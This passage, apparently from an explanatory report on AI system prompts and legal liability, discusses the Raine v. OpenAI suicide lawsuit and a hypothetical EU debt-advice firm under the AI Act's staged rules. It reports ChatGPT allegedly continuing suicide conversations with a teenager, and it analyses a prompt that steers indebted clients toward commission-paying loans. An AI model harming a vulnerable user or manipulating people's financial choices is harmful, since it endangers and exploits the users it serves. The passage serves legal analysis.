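*Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in California in August 2025, comes closer to a dispute about written instructions. In an amended complaint, the parents alleged that OpenAI had loosened its rules for conversations about suicide in the year before their son's death, so that ChatGPT would continue them instead of ending them. The rules were in OpenAI's Model Spec, not a system prompt. OpenAI denied that it had caused the death and argued that their son had misused ChatGPT.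 To test the parents' claim, a court would need dated versions of the rules so that it could compare what they required before and after each change. It would also have to find out whether the model followed them.

### The debt-advice firm under EU law

Suppose the firm works in the EU. The AI Act's rules take effect in stages. An amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed some of them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains. The table follows the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

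| Applies from | Rules | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Banned practices | It must not exploit clients' financial distress in ways that cause serious harm |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of model providers | None, because they fall on companies such as OpenAI |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency | Clients must know that they are dealing with an AI |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | None, unless the assistant gets such a purpose |
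| August 2, 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products | None |

The transparency duty already binds the firm. The Commission published guidelines on the duty two weeks before it took effect (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). The amending regulation did not postpone it for chatbots, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The firm could add a line to its prompt telling the assistant to identify itself as an AI, but a fixed notice above the chat window would be safer because it doesn't depend on the model following the prompt.

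The assistant is probably not high-risk today. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring among the uses that the December 2027 rules cover, but telling people which bill to pay first is not credit scoring. That could change if the manager added this line to the prompt: "After each conversation, rate from 1 to 10 how likely the client is to repay a loan." If the firm offered those ratings to a lender, it would probably have turned its assistant into a credit-scoring system. The firm would then have the full set of duties for high-risk providers, even though the model and the 500 conversations were the same as before.

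Under the Act's transitional rules, high-risk systems already on the market before the deadline generally come under the new duties only if their design later changes significantly. A firm that added the rating line before the deadline might therefore escape the duties until its next significant design change, and it could dispute whether a prompt edit counts as a design change.

The manager also instructed the assistant to recommend loans from a lender that pays commission. The Act bans AI that exploits people's economic situation to materially distort their behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. Steering people in debt toward unsuitable loans might qualify. A regulator would need evidence of the effect on clients, and an auditor could supply some of it by comparing the assistant's answers with and without the instruction.

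A client who loses her home can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, but the Act doesn't entitle her to compensation. She would have to sue under national contract or negligence law. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss. In a negligence case, she would need to show what the assistant told her and that the firm was careless. She wouldn't need to show which sentence in the prompt caused the error, and the firm couldn't use its contract with OpenAI as a defense against her.
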